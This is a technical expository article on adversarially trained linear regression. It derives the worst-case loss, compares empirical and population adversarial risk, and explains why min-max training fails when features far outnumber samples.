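# Empirical and population adversarial risk in high-dimensional regression: when min-max training fails

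## What are the empirical and the population adversarial risk?

Adversarial training fits a predictive model so that its predictions stay accurate when someone deliberately alters the inputs. Much of the interest in it comes from image recognition, where a change too small for the eye to notice can make a neural network assign the wrong label. In adversarial training, a hypothetical adversary makes the most damaging change to each training example that a fixed budget allows, and the fitting procedure looks for the model with the lowest average loss under those changes. The method is also called min-max training because it minimises over models the loss that the adversary maximises over changes.

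A low training loss is only useful if the loss on new data is also low, and often it isn't. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, remark that adversarially trained models still make large errors on new attacked points, often much larger than their adversarial training error. Linear regression is a good setting for studying this gap because one can write both quantities exactly.

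### Linear regression and its adversary

A linear regression predicts a number y, the label, from a vector x of d numbers, the features. The model consists of d weights, the parameter θ, and its prediction is the weighted sum xᵀθ. The residual r = y − xᵀθ is what the prediction misses, and the squared loss is r². The training sample holds n pairs of features and labels. Theory usually assumes that the labels come from a true parameter θ0:

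y = xᵀθ0 + noise

The noise has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of x. The features have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. In the simplest case, called isotropic, Σ = I, so the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.

The standard risk of θ is the expected squared residual on a new, unaltered point. It equals ‖θ − θ0‖²_Σ + σ², where ‖a‖²_Σ = aᵀΣa is the average square of xᵀa. A model that always predicts zero has standard risk v² = θ0ᵀΣθ0 + σ², the variance of the label. Altering x doesn't change that model's predictions, so its adversarial risk is also v². A fitted model should have a risk below v² to be useful.

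The adversary may replace x by x + u, for any u of norm at most ε, but may not change the label. The number ε is the attack radius. The two norms that matter most here are the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary length, and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest entry in absolute value. An ℓ∞ attack may therefore shift every feature by up to ε at once. Whether a radius is small depends on the scale of the data. When Σ = I, a typical feature vector has length about √d, and Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, count an ℓ2 attack as small only if ε is far below √d. With 1,000 features, the typical length is about 32, so a radius of 0.5 is under 2% of it.

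The empirical adversarial risk of θ is the average, over the n training points, of the worst squared loss the adversary can cause at each. The population adversarial risk is the expected worst-case loss on a new point from the same distribution. Min-max training chooses the θ that minimises the empirical adversarial risk. *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) describes the usual algorithm, which repeatedly computes the worst change to every training point for the current θ, then holds those changes fixed and adjusts θ slightly to reduce the loss. The worst changes can be computed with a formula for a linear model, but finding them for a neural network requires a separate search.

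### The worst loss at one point

Changing x to x + u changes the residual from r to r − uᵀθ. The adversary therefore affects the residual only through the single number uᵀθ, however many features there are.

How far can that number go? The largest value of uᵀθ over all u of size 1 is, by definition, the dual norm of θ, written ‖θ‖ from here on. With a budget of ε the maximum is ε‖θ‖. Flipping the sign of u gives the minimum, −ε‖θ‖, and shrinking u gives everything in between. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, uses exactly this step for ℓ2 attacks. What remains is to maximise (r − t)² over t between −ε‖θ‖ and ε‖θ‖. This is a parabola that opens upwards, so the maximum sits at an end of the interval, namely the end whose sign is opposite to that of r. Hence

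worst loss at (x, y) = (|r| + ε‖θ‖)²

With a residual of 1, a dual norm of 2 and a radius of 0.1, the adversary can push the prediction a further 0.2 away from the label, raising the loss from 1 to 1.2² = 1.44.

The dual norm depends on the attack. For ℓ2 attacks it is the ℓ2 norm, and the most damaging change points along θ or directly against it. For ℓ∞ attacks it is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, because the adversary moves every feature by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. The parameter θ = (1.2, 1.6) has ℓ2 norm 2 and ℓ1 norm 2.8, so an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1 brings the loss in the example to 1.28² ≈ 1.64. The difference between the norms is modest with two features, but with d equal weights the ℓ1 norm is √d times the ℓ2 norm, which makes ℓ∞ attacks very damaging to a model that spreads its weight over many features.

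Ribeiro and colleagues prove the closed form for every norm. Averaging it over the sample and multiplying out the square gives

empirical adversarial risk = mean r² + 2ε‖θ‖ · mean|r| + ε²‖θ‖²

where "mean" stands for the average over the training points. This function is convex in θ, as *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) points out, so it has no local minima other than the global one. If min-max training gives a bad linear model, then, it is not because the optimiser got stuck in the wrong valley.

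For ℓ2 attacks, the expression closely resembles the ridge regression objective, mean r² + λ‖θ‖², where λ is a chosen penalty weight. The term ε²‖θ‖² is a ridge penalty. The middle term, which ridge regression lacks, multiplies the size of θ by the average size of the training residuals, so it shrinks as the training fit improves. At an interpolator, a parameter that fits every training label exactly, the first two terms are zero and the empirical adversarial risk is ε²‖θ‖², however well or badly the parameter predicts new data.

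*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) also treats the same formula as a case of distributionally robust regression, which minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions. Here the set contains every distribution obtained from the training sample by moving the features of each point by at most ε (a ball in the ∞-Wasserstein distance). Min-max training therefore comes with a guarantee, but only for distributions close to the sample. When Σ = I, two independent feature vectors lie about √(2d) apart, so for a fixed ε and a large d, the distribution that generates new data is far outside the set.

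### The same loss on new data

The population version has the same three terms, with expectations where the sample averages were: E r² + 2ε‖θ‖ · E|r| + ε²‖θ‖². To go further one needs E|r|, and this is where Gaussian features and noise help. The residual is then a sum of Gaussian variables, hence Gaussian itself, with mean zero and variance equal to the standard risk. The average absolute value of such a variable is c0 = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times its standard deviation. For ℓ2 attacks that gives

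population adversarial risk = ‖θ−θ0‖²_Σ + σ² + ε²‖θ‖² + 2εc0‖θ‖√(‖θ−θ0‖²_Σ + σ²)

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derive this formula for Σ = I, and Xing, Song and Cheng give it for general Σ. Dohmatob and Scetbon state it for any attack norm, with the dual norm in place of the length. The Gaussian assumption affects only c0. For other distributions, the ratio E|r|/√(E r²), which never exceeds 1, replaces c0.

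The table evaluates the formula with Σ = I, ‖θ0‖ = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, so that v² = 2. The last column uses a different definition of error, discussed below.

| Parameter | Standard risk | Adversarial risk, error against y | Adversarial risk, error against xᵀθ0, plus σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ0 | 1.00 | 2.05 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 θ0 | 1.04 | 1.85 | 1.33 |
| 0.52 θ0 | 1.23 | 1.76 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

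The true parameter, which nothing can beat on unaltered data, does slightly worse under this attack than a model that always predicts zero.

### The robust optimum

The parameter θ* that minimises the population adversarial risk is the robust optimum. Dohmatob and Scetbon explain why it lies between θ0 and zero: the standard risk is smallest at θ0, the dual norm is smallest at zero, and the population formula trades one against the other. For ℓ2 attacks the compromise has the form

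θ* = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σθ0

which is also what ridge regression with penalty λ would return if it had unlimited data. A direction in which the features have variance κ keeps a fraction κ/(κ + λ) of its weight, so the directions with little variation lose the most. When Σ = I every direction loses the same fraction and θ* is a rescaled θ0.

λ is awkward to compute because it depends on ε, θ0, Σ and σ through an equation that has θ* on both sides. In the example above, λ is about 0.93, which gives the 0.52 θ0 in the table. Dohmatob and Scetbon show that the simple choice λ = ε² has a risk within a constant factor of the optimum. A direct calculation shows that this factor is at most 1 + c0 ≈ 1.8, because the cross term in the population formula is at most c0 times the sum of the other terms, and λ = ε² minimises that sum. In the example, λ = ε² = 0.25 gives 0.8 θ0 and a risk of 1.85, about 5% above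 the optimum.

The robust optimum is exactly zero once ε is large enough. Ridge regression has no such cut-off because its penalty is flat at the origin, so a small step away from zero adds almost no penalty. The adversarial risk has a kink there. For Σ = I, moving a short distance h from zero along θ0 lowers the standard risk by about 2h‖θ0‖ and raises the cross term by about 2εc0hv. The move reduces the adversarial risk only if ε < ‖θ0‖/(c0v). Since the risk is convex, a parameter that no small step can improve is the global minimum, so the robust optimum is zero from ε = ‖θ0‖/(c0v) upwards, which is 0.89 in the example. For general Σ, the numerator becomes ‖Σθ0‖. The kink also causes practical problems. Xing, Song and Cheng found that the training loss kept fluctuating under a strong attack, and they replaced the attack with a smoothed version that weakens as the gradient of the loss approaches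 zero.

The training sample also has a cut-off. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that zero minimises the empirical adversarial risk exactly when ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where X stacks the n feature vectors as rows, y here lists the n labels, and the numerator uses the attack's norm. With plenty of data, the numerator divided by n approaches ‖Σθ0‖ and the denominator divided by n approaches c0v, so the two cut-offs agree. With many features per sample, they differ because Xᵀy/n also includes chance correlations between the labels and each of the d features. For Σ = I, the expected squared length of Xᵀy/n is about ‖θ0‖² + v²d/n. In the running example with ten features per sample, the cut-off is near 4.1 in the training sample and 0.89 in the population. At every radius between those values, the linear model with the lowest population adversarial risk predicts zero, but min-max training returns a nonzero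 model.

### Error against the label or against the true prediction

Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, mostly measure error against xᵀθ0, the true model's noiseless prediction, rather than against y. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, do the same for general regression functions and cite seven earlier papers that follow this convention. With this convention, the population formula loses both of its σ² terms.

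The choice is an assumption about what the adversary knows. To maximise (y − xᵀθ)², the adversary has to know the sign of the residual, which depends on the noise in a label that may not exist yet. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) argues that in practice, usually neither the adversary nor the defender has access to the future label. Such an adversary maximises the expected loss given x, which is the error against xᵀθ0 plus a constant σ². The last column of the table shows that this reverses the ranking of the parameters, making θ0 the best of the four.

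The thresholds also depend on which error is used. When Σ = I and error is measured against xᵀθ0, the robust optimum is θ0 for every radius up to c0 ≈ 0.80 and zero for every radius from 1/c0 ≈ 1.25 upwards. In between, Xing, Zhang and Cheng obtain λ = (ε² − εc0)/(1 − εc0). Sabelli cites the lower threshold for least squares, but it holds only for the noise-free error. If error is measured against y and σ is above zero, any positive attack radius moves the optimum away from θ0, because the square root in the population formula is then smooth at θ0 and a small step does not increase it to first order. A threshold from one paper therefore carries over to another only if both use the same error. The formulas that follow use error against y.

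### The gap between the two risks

Subtract the empirical adversarial risk from the population adversarial risk at the same θ. The term ε²‖θ‖² appears in both and cancels:

gap = (E r² − mean r²) + 2ε‖θ‖ (E|r| − mean|r|)

The identity needs no Gaussian assumption and holds for any attack norm, provided θ is measured in the dual norm. The first bracket is the ordinary gap between the standard risk and the training error, which is present even without an adversary. The second bracket is the same gap for absolute residuals, and the attack multiplies it by 2ε‖θ‖. The attack therefore amplifies a discrepancy that the fit already had, more so when ‖θ‖ is larger, rather than adding a new source of error on unseen data.

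Suppose a fitted parameter has length 0.5, leaves no residual on the training sample and has an expected squared residual of 2 on new data. At ε = 0.5, its empirical adversarial risk is 0.06 and its population adversarial risk is 2.63 if the data are Gaussian. The first bracket contributes 2 to the gap of about 2.56, and the second term contributes 0.56. In the running example, where v² = 2, predicting zero would have given a lower population adversarial risk.

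For a parameter fixed before seeing the data, both brackets shrink roughly like 1/√n, whatever d is. This argument doesn't apply to the trained parameter, because training chooses θ to make the residuals small on the same points used in the sample averages. How small it can make them depends mainly on d relative to n, and the theory splits into three regimes. In the first, d is much smaller than n; Xing, Song and Cheng require the stronger condition that d² is small compared with n, up to logarithmic factors. In the proportional regime, which Javanmard and colleagues analyse, d and n grow together with d/n fixed. In the third, d/n grows without limit, and the gap at the trained parameter can be as large as v², the whole variance of the label.

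## When does a small training loss under attack guarantee a small risk on new data?

The usual way to control the gap at the trained parameter is to bound it at every candidate at once. If the two risks differ by at most η at every parameter in the set that training searches, then they differ by at most η at the trained parameter, however training arrived at it. Statisticians call this uniform convergence. Write θ̂ for the parameter that min-max training returns and θ* for the robust optimum. Then, with all risks adversarial,

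population risk at θ̂ ≤ empirical risk at θ̂ + η ≤ empirical risk at θ* + η ≤ population risk at θ* + 2η

Only the first step is difficult. The middle step holds because θ̂ minimises the empirical risk. The last step concerns only θ*, which doesn't depend on the sample, so its error is of order 1/√n in any dimension.

The number of features affects how large the gap can be. Suppose Σ = I, there is no noise, and the parameter is θ0 + β, where β has length 1. The first bracket of the gap is then 1 minus the average of (xᵀβ)² over the sample. With n = 1,000 and β fixed in advance, it is typically about 0.045 in size. If β can depend on the data, the bracket can be as large as 1 minus the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, the sample's estimate of Σ. With 10 features, this maximum is a little under 0.2. With more than 1,000 features, it is exactly 1, because some β is orthogonal to every training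 point and causes no training error.

The gap also grows with the size of θ, so no useful η covers all parameters. Fortunately, min-max training limits its own search. The parameter θ̂ does at least as well on the training sample as zero does, and the empirical adversarial risk of zero is the mean of y². The risk of θ̂ is at least ε²‖θ̂‖², which gives

‖θ̂‖ ≤ √(mean y²)/ε ≈ v/ε

In the running example, with v² = 2 and ε = 0.5, this is about 2.8. Because ‖θ̂‖ is the dual norm, ℓ2 attacks confine the trained parameter to an ℓ2 ball (all parameters with ℓ2 norm at most some radius W), and ℓ∞ attacks confine it to an ℓ1 ball.

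### How the bound depends on the set searched

Rademacher complexity is a standard measure of how much room a set of candidates leaves for overfitting. Attach a random sign sᵢ, plus or minus one, to each training point, and see how well the best candidate function h in the set can match the signs:

complexity = E max over h of (1/n) Σ sᵢ h(xᵢ, yᵢ)

A set that can match arbitrary signs can also match the noise in the labels. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, start from the classical theorem for losses between 0 and B. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

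population risk ≤ empirical risk + 2B · complexity + 3B√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

where the complexity is that of the losses, not of the predictions. The same bound holds for the two adversarial risks once the worst-case loss replaces the ordinary one. They also cite a bound in the other direction, by which the largest gap in the set is at least of the order of the complexity.

For linear predictions without an attack, the complexity over a ball of radius W is W/n times the expected size of the vector Σ sᵢxᵢ, measured in the norm dual to that of the ball. When the features are Gaussian with Σ = I, this vector has d independent entries, each of variance n. Its length is about √(nd), so an ℓ2 ball has complexity of about W√(d/n). Its largest entry is at most about √(2n log(2d)), so an ℓ1 ball has complexity of at most about W√(2 log(2d)/n). The table gives both for W = 1 and n = 100.

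| Features d | ℓ2 ball | ℓ1 ball |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.54 |

The ℓ1 ball is so much better in high dimension because it has little room for parameters that spread their weight.

Yin and colleagues prove that an ℓ∞ attack raises the complexity by at most εW√(d/n) over an ℓ2 ball of radius W and by at most εW/√n over an ℓ1 ball of radius W. They also prove that, up to a constant factor, the adversarial complexity is at least as large as these terms, so the dependence on d over an ℓ2 ball is unavoidable. It arises because the attack subtracts ε‖θ‖₁ from the margin by which a classifier gets a point right, and ‖θ‖₁ can be as large as W√d within the ℓ2 ball.

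Khim and Loh (2018) reach a more optimistic-sounding conclusion in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, where the attack essentially adds a term of order 1/√n to the usual bound, plus a contribution to the empirical risk. The two results are compatible because Khim and Loh's extra term is ε/√n times the largest dual norm in the set, and for ℓ∞ attacks this norm includes the factor √d. For ℓ2 attacks the dual norm is the ℓ2 norm itself, so the attack adds only εW/√n, which is small compared with the W√(d/n) already present without an attack.

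These bounds are for classifiers. Yin and colleagues assume labels of ±1 and a loss that is bounded and Lipschitz (it changes at most in proportion to the change in the prediction). Squared loss with Gaussian labels is neither, but a direct calculation with the two brackets of the gap shows that the dependence on the ball carries over to linear regression. The absolute residual in the second bracket is Lipschitz in the prediction, so its gap is at most of the order of the complexities in the table. In the first bracket, the part that is quadratic in β = θ − θ0 is βᵀ(Σ − XᵀX/n)β. This is at most ‖β‖₂² times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference matrix, which is of order √(d/n) if n is at least d. It is also at most ‖β‖₁² times the largest absolute entry of that matrix, which is of order √(log d/n). The noise terms scale no worse with d and n.

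For ℓ2 attacks on Gaussian data, with v and ε fixed, min-max training comes close to the robust optimum once n is much larger than d. For ℓ∞ attacks, the better rate is possible only if the radius v/ε of the ball stays moderate. When ε = 1/√d, the radius is v√d and the advantage disappears.

When n is smaller than d, the ℓ2 bound is useless because it allows a gap larger than v². This does not prove that training fails, since a large complexity means only that some candidate in the ball has a large gap, and training might avoid that candidate. The evidence from classification is suggestive, though. In experiments on images of handwritten digits, Yin and colleagues found that the adversarial gap grew with the number of features and that an ℓ1 penalty reduced it.

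### When the two risks have the same shape

Uniform convergence of the risks does not show how to find the minimiser. If the loss is not convex, the empirical risk may have local minima that the population risk lacks, and gradient descent may stop at one of them. In *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016) address this by also proving uniform convergence of the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient is the vector of the risk's slopes in the d coordinate directions, and the Hessian is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes its curvature.

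Their general theorem concerns parameters in an ℓ2 ball of radius r and has three assumptions about the loss at a single data point:

- The gradient is sub-Gaussian with parameter τ², meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance τ² in every direction.
- The curvature in any fixed direction is sub-exponential, which allows somewhat heavier tails.
- The Hessian is a Lipschitz function of θ, with a Lipschitz constant whose expectation is finite and grows at most polynomially in d. The population Hessian must also be bounded at one point of the ball, by a number that grows no faster than that.

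If n ≥ Cd log d, then with probability at least 1 − δ the empirical and population gradients differ by at most τ√(Cd log n/n) everywhere in the ball. With the same probability, the Hessians differ by at most τ²√(Cd log n/n) in operator norm. The factor C depends only logarithmically on r, τ and δ.

A second theorem turns this into a statement about stationary points, where the gradient is zero. Suppose that the population gradient is longer than some a > 0 on the boundary of the ball. Suppose also that wherever its length is at most a, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least b > 0 in absolute value. Then, if

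n ≥ 4Cd log n · max(τ²/a², τ⁴/b²)

the stationary points of the two risks match one to one, minima with minima and saddles with saddles. With a somewhat larger n, each matched pair lies within (2τ/b)√(Cd log n/n). Mei and colleagues tested the sample condition on a non-convex classification problem by running gradient descent from ten random starting points on each of 100 simulated data sets. The share of data sets on which all runs reached the same point rose quickly from 0 to 1 as n grew, at a sample size roughly proportional to d log d.

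This argument fails when there are more parameters than samples, but a second version works if θ0 is sparse, with only s nonzero coefficients. It keeps the assumptions on the Hessian and adds two on the gradient. All the gradient's entries must be bounded, and along the direction θ − θ0 it must depend on θ only through a linear function of the data. For n ≥ C₂s log(nd), the two Hessians then agree to within τ²√(C₂s log(nd)/n), but only at sparse parameters and along sparse directions. The gradients agree only along θ − θ0, with an error proportional to the ℓ1 norm of θ − θ0.

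Nothing in the data forces training to stay among sparse parameters, so Mei and colleagues add an ℓ1 penalty to the empirical risk. In their applications, every stationary point then lies close to θ0 once n ≥ Cs log d. The paper's introduction gives the same rate for a unique local minimum, but the theorems require n ≥ Cs log²d. Either condition can hold when d is much larger than n. In one of their examples, with 62 tissue samples and 2,000 gene expression levels, descent from different starting points converged to a single parameter. This is evidence of a benign landscape, but they say they were not studying the model's accuracy.

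### Kinks in the adversarial loss

None of these theorems covers the adversarial regression loss (|r| + ε‖θ‖)² as it stands. The loss has a kink at θ = 0 and also wherever the residual r is zero. As θ crosses the set where xᵀθ = y, the gradient jumps by a vector of length 4ε‖θ‖ · ‖x‖₂, so the Hessian doesn't exist there and can't satisfy a Lipschitz condition. The empirical risk has one such set for each of the n training points, and an interpolator lies in all of them.

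Even without an attack, squared loss has a milder problem. Its gradient −2rx is a product of two Gaussian quantities, so its tails are too heavy for the first assumption. Mei and colleagues have a theorem on "robust regression", but "robust" there refers to outlying labels, and the theorem requires a loss with bounded slope, which also excludes squared loss.

Are the kinks fatal, then? Probably not. Mei and colleagues remark that one can approximate losses without derivatives by smooth ones at little practical cost. In the population risk, averaging over the noise already removes the kinks at zero residuals. Xing, Song and Cheng show that for σ > 0 the population adversarial risk is differentiable everywhere except at θ = 0. Their smoothed attack removes the remaining kink. If g is the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to x, this attack keeps the direction of the original one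 and multiplies its size by

g/√(g² + ξ²)

for some small ξ > 0. In a linear model g = 2|r| · ‖θ‖, so the factor goes to zero both at θ = 0 and at r = 0. With ξ = 0.05, the adversary has practically its full budget when |r| · ‖θ‖ = 1, and about 37% of it when |r| · ‖θ‖ = 0.01. The cross term 2ε‖θ‖ · |r| of the loss becomes 4εr²‖θ‖²/√(4r²‖θ‖² + ξ²), which contains only squares of r and ‖θ‖ and therefore has no kink.

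With this device, Xing, Song and Cheng prove a positive result for min-max training under ℓ2 attacks. The radius ε is fixed, the data are Gaussian, the eigenvalues of Σ stay between two positive constants, and gradient descent starts from a parameter no longer than a constant times v. The number of features may grow, provided that

log n · √(d²/n) → 0

If the step size and number of steps are suitable and ξ shrinks at a suitable rate, the smoothed training loss decreases in every iteration with probability tending to 1. The difference between the smoothed population risk of the final parameter θ̂ and the minimal adversarial risk tends to zero when divided by v², and ‖θ̂ − θ*‖/v also tends to zero.

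The convergence of the parameter is the more valuable part of the result. A smoothed attack is weaker than the real one, so a low smoothed risk does not by itself imply a low adversarial risk. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) raises a similar objection to work on neural networks, that a complexity bound for a surrogate loss doesn't bound the gap of the adversarial loss. The objection doesn't apply here because θ̂ converges to θ* and the true population risk is continuous in θ, so the true risk of θ̂ converges to that of θ*.

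The theorem guarantees the performance of θ*, which has a higher standard risk (the risk on unaltered data) than θ0. In this regime, least squares converges to θ0 and min-max training converges to θ*, so the difference between their standard risks does not vanish with more data. In the running example, where θ* = 0.52 θ0, the difference converges to 0.23.

The condition on the sample size is demanding because n must exceed d² by more than a factor of log²n. For d = 10, log n · √(d²/n) is still 2.2 at n = 1,000 and falls to 0.1 only at about two million samples. The direct argument above needs only n much larger than d for the exact minimiser of the empirical risk. The d² requirement may therefore come from the proof, which has to follow gradient descent step by step, rather than from the problem. Xing, Song and Cheng remark that (d log d)/n → 0 is enough for a version of the training loss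 with an ℓ1 penalty, even if θ0 is not sparse.

The simulation for this regime uses d = 10, n = 1,000, Σ = I, σ = 1, θ0 with all ten entries equal to 1, and attack radius ε = 3. With smoothing at ξ = 0.05, the training loss stops fluctuating, and the true adversarial loss on test data also falls steadily.

This experiment is good evidence that smoothing helps the optimiser, but weak evidence about generalisation. Here v² = 11 and ‖θ0‖ = √10, so the robust optimum is zero when the radius exceeds ‖θ0‖/(c0v) ≈ 1.2. At ε = 3 the best model therefore predicts zero for every input. With this much data the training cut-off is also near 1.2, so the empirical minimiser is zero too. Both minimisers are exactly at the kink, which is the hardest case for gradient descent, but there is nothing to learn from the features in this case.

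### Missing curvature

Smoothing the loss can't help when d exceeds n. A guarantee against spurious local minima can't help either, since the adversarial risks of linear regression have none. The problem is a lack of curvature. The Hessian of the mean squared residual is 2XᵀX/n, which has rank at most n, while the Hessian of its population counterpart is 2Σ. With 100 samples and 1,000 features, θ can move in at least 900 independent directions without changing any training prediction. When Σ = I, the population Hessian has curvature 2 in each of those directions. The two Hessians therefore differ by at least 2 at every θ, so the empirical Hessian doesn't converge uniformly to the population Hessian here, however smooth the loss is.

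The attack does put some curvature back into the empirical risk, but it pulls in a direction that has nothing to do with θ0. Along a flat direction the residuals are constant, so an ℓ2 attack affects the empirical adversarial risk only through the length of θ, and the risk is lowest where θ has no component in that direction. Min-max training thus sets all the flat components to zero, for any ε > 0. If Σ = I and θ0 doesn't depend on the sample, these components hold on average a fraction 1 − n/d of the squared length of θ0. The expected standard risk of the trained parameter is then at least

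σ² + (1 − n/d)‖θ0‖²

With ten features per sample, this is 1.9 in the running example, compared with 2 for predicting zero. Ridge regression loses the same components, so this part of the error comes from too few samples, not from the min-max formulation. The sparse theorem of Mei and colleagues avoids the problem because it requires curvature only along sparse directions, which a random data matrix can have with far fewer than d samples.

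Xing, Zhang and Cheng cite the journal version of Mei and colleagues' landscape paper when they explain why min-max training needs help from sparsity or grouping. They write that when d is much larger than n, the empirical (adversarial) risk "may no longer converge to the population risk". The citation supports little more than this cautious wording. Mei and colleagues prove that n above d log d is sufficient for convergence, for smooth losses without an adversary. They also call the condition nearly optimal, because nobody can estimate d parameters from fewer than d binary labels. They do not prove that the risks differ when the condition fails, and they don't discuss attacks on the features. For linear regression, the rank of XᵀX shows that the empirical and population curvatures differ. How much the adversarial risks differ depends on how closely the trained parameter fits the noise in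 the labels.

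## What goes wrong when there are far more features than samples?

When d exceeds n, a linear model can fit every training label exactly, noise included. The n equations xᵢᵀθ = yᵢ then have infinitely many solutions, provided that no training vector is a combination of the others, which has probability 1 for Gaussian features. Xing and colleagues analyse the shortest solution, the minimum-norm interpolator

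θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

where X is again the matrix of training features and y the vector of labels. Ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss converges to it if it starts from zero and takes small steps. Min-max training under ℓ2 attacks leads to the same parameter over a wide range of attack radii, and its low training risk then says almost nothing about new data.

### How a short parameter fits every label

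The squared length of the interpolator is ‖θ̂‖² = yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. The entries of XXᵀ are the inner products of the training vectors. When Σ = I, the inner product of a vector with itself is about d, while two different vectors have an inner product of about √d in size. With 1,000 features, that is 1,000 against 32. If d is far above n, XXᵀ is therefore close to d times the identity matrix, and

‖θ̂‖² ≈ ‖y‖²/d ≈ v²n/d

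The same approximation explains how such a short parameter vector can fit all the labels. The vector θ̂ is roughly the sum of the vectors (yᵢ/d)xᵢ. At training point i, the i-th of these contributes (yᵢ/d)‖xᵢ‖² ≈ yᵢ to the prediction, and the others contribute little. A new point is nearly orthogonal to all the training vectors, so its prediction is close to zero, with standard deviation ‖θ̂‖ ≈ v√(n/d).

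Both adversarial risks follow from this. All the training residuals are zero, so the empirical adversarial risk is ε²‖θ̂‖² ≈ ε²v²n/d, which tends to zero as d/n grows. For the population risk, Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, give a bound that needs no Gaussian assumption:

√(standard risk) ≤ √(population adversarial risk) ≤ √(standard risk) + ε‖θ‖

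As ‖θ̂‖ shrinks, the predictions on new points shrink towards zero, so the standard risk tends to v². The term ε‖θ̂‖ vanishes too, so the population adversarial risk has the same limit.

Xing and colleagues prove this in Lemma 1 for Gaussian data and a general Σ whose eigenvalues stay between two positive constants. If d/n → ∞, then ‖θ̂‖²/v² is at most of order n/d. With probability tending to 1, the empirical adversarial risk divided by v² tends to 0, and the population adversarial risk divided by v² tends to 1. The lemma also covers their smoothed attack, for any value of the smoothing parameter ξ. To prove it, they split ‖θ̂‖² into one part from θ0 and another from the noise, and show that both are small.

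### A worked example

Xing and colleagues simulate this regime with n = 20 and d = 1,000. The first ten coefficients of θ0 are 1 and the rest are 0, and the noise variance is 1, so ‖θ0‖² = 10 and v² = 11. They train at attack radii of 0, 0.01 and 0.1 and repeat the experiment 100 times. The training loss falls to around zero at all three radii, and the three curves overlap. The adversarial loss on test data levels off at a constant well above zero.

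The formulas show roughly where it should level off. Ribeiro and Schön split the standard risk and the squared length of the interpolator into signal and noise parts. For Gaussian features with Σ = I, the expected values work out as

‖θ̂‖²: (n/d)‖θ0‖² + σ²n/(d − n − 1)

standard risk: σ² + (1 − n/d)‖θ0‖² + σ²n/(d − n − 1)

These are 0.220 and 10.82 in the example. Putting them into the population formula gives an adversarial risk of 10.85 at ε = 0.01 and 11.07 at ε = 0.1. The next table compares five parameters at ε = 0.1. All the numbers are calculated from the formulas, not measured in the simulation, and the empirical risks are approximate averages over training samples.

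| Parameter | Empirical adversarial risk | Population adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.002 | 11.07 |
| θ0 plus the shortest correction that fits the noise | 0.10 | 1.63 |
| Robust optimum, 0.97 θ0 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| θ0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 0 | 11.00 | 11.00 |

The parameter with the lowest empirical risk has the highest population risk, slightly above that of predicting zero. The parameter in the second row also interpolates the data, and its population risk is close to the optimum. Its empirical risk is about 45 times that of the minimum-norm interpolator because it contains θ0 and so has a larger norm.

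So an exact fit is not necessarily harmful. But computing the good interpolator requires knowing θ0, so its existence doesn't show what interpolating methods can achieve from data alone. For nonparametric regression, Peng and Yang address this by proving lower and upper bounds on the minimax adversarial risk over all interpolating estimators.

For a fixed radius, min-max training is slightly worse than predicting zero, although both have a population risk of v² in the limit. The interpolator recovers a little of θ0, which lowers the standard risk by about (n/d)(‖θ0‖² − σ²), but the attack adds a cross term of about 2εc0v²√(n/d). When n/d is small, its square root is much larger than n/d, so the cross term outweighs the reduction and the population risk approaches v² from above. In the example, this happens at radii above about 0.07. The table keeps n = 20, ε = 0.1 and the ten nonzero coefficients,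 and varies d.

| Features d | ‖θ̂‖² | Empirical adversarial risk | Standard risk | Population adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.25 | 0.023 | 9.25 | 10.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.220 | 0.0022 | 10.82 | 11.07 |
| 5,000 | 0.044 | 0.0004 | 10.96 | 11.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.0022 | 0.00002 | 11.00 | 11.02 |

The trained model beats predicting zero by a modest margin with five features per sample but not with 50 or more, while its training risk keeps falling.

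### What gradient descent does

Lemma 1 concerns a particular parameter and leaves open whether min-max training finds it. Theorem 5 of Xing and colleagues deals with the algorithm. It keeps the assumptions of the lemma and adds three conditions:

- The ratio d/n grows fast enough that log n · √(n/d) → 0.
- The step size is small enough that, multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, it stays below 1.
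- Gradient descent starts from θ = 0 and stops at the first iteration T at which the root mean square of the training residuals is below v/√(log n).

Then, for any ξ > 0, the algorithm stops after finitely many steps with probability tending to 1. At that point, when divided by v², the smoothed empirical risk tends to 0 and the smoothed population risk tends to 1.

The proof compares the path of min-max training with that of ordinary training from the same starting point. The gradient of the empirical adversarial risk is the ordinary gradient plus terms from the attack. While the residuals are still sizeable, the ordinary gradient dominates because X has large singular values when d is large. By a direct estimate for the example at ε = 0.1, the attack terms are at most about 4% of the ordinary gradient at the stopping point. Min-max training therefore takes nearly the same steps as least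 squares, which explains why the three training curves overlap.

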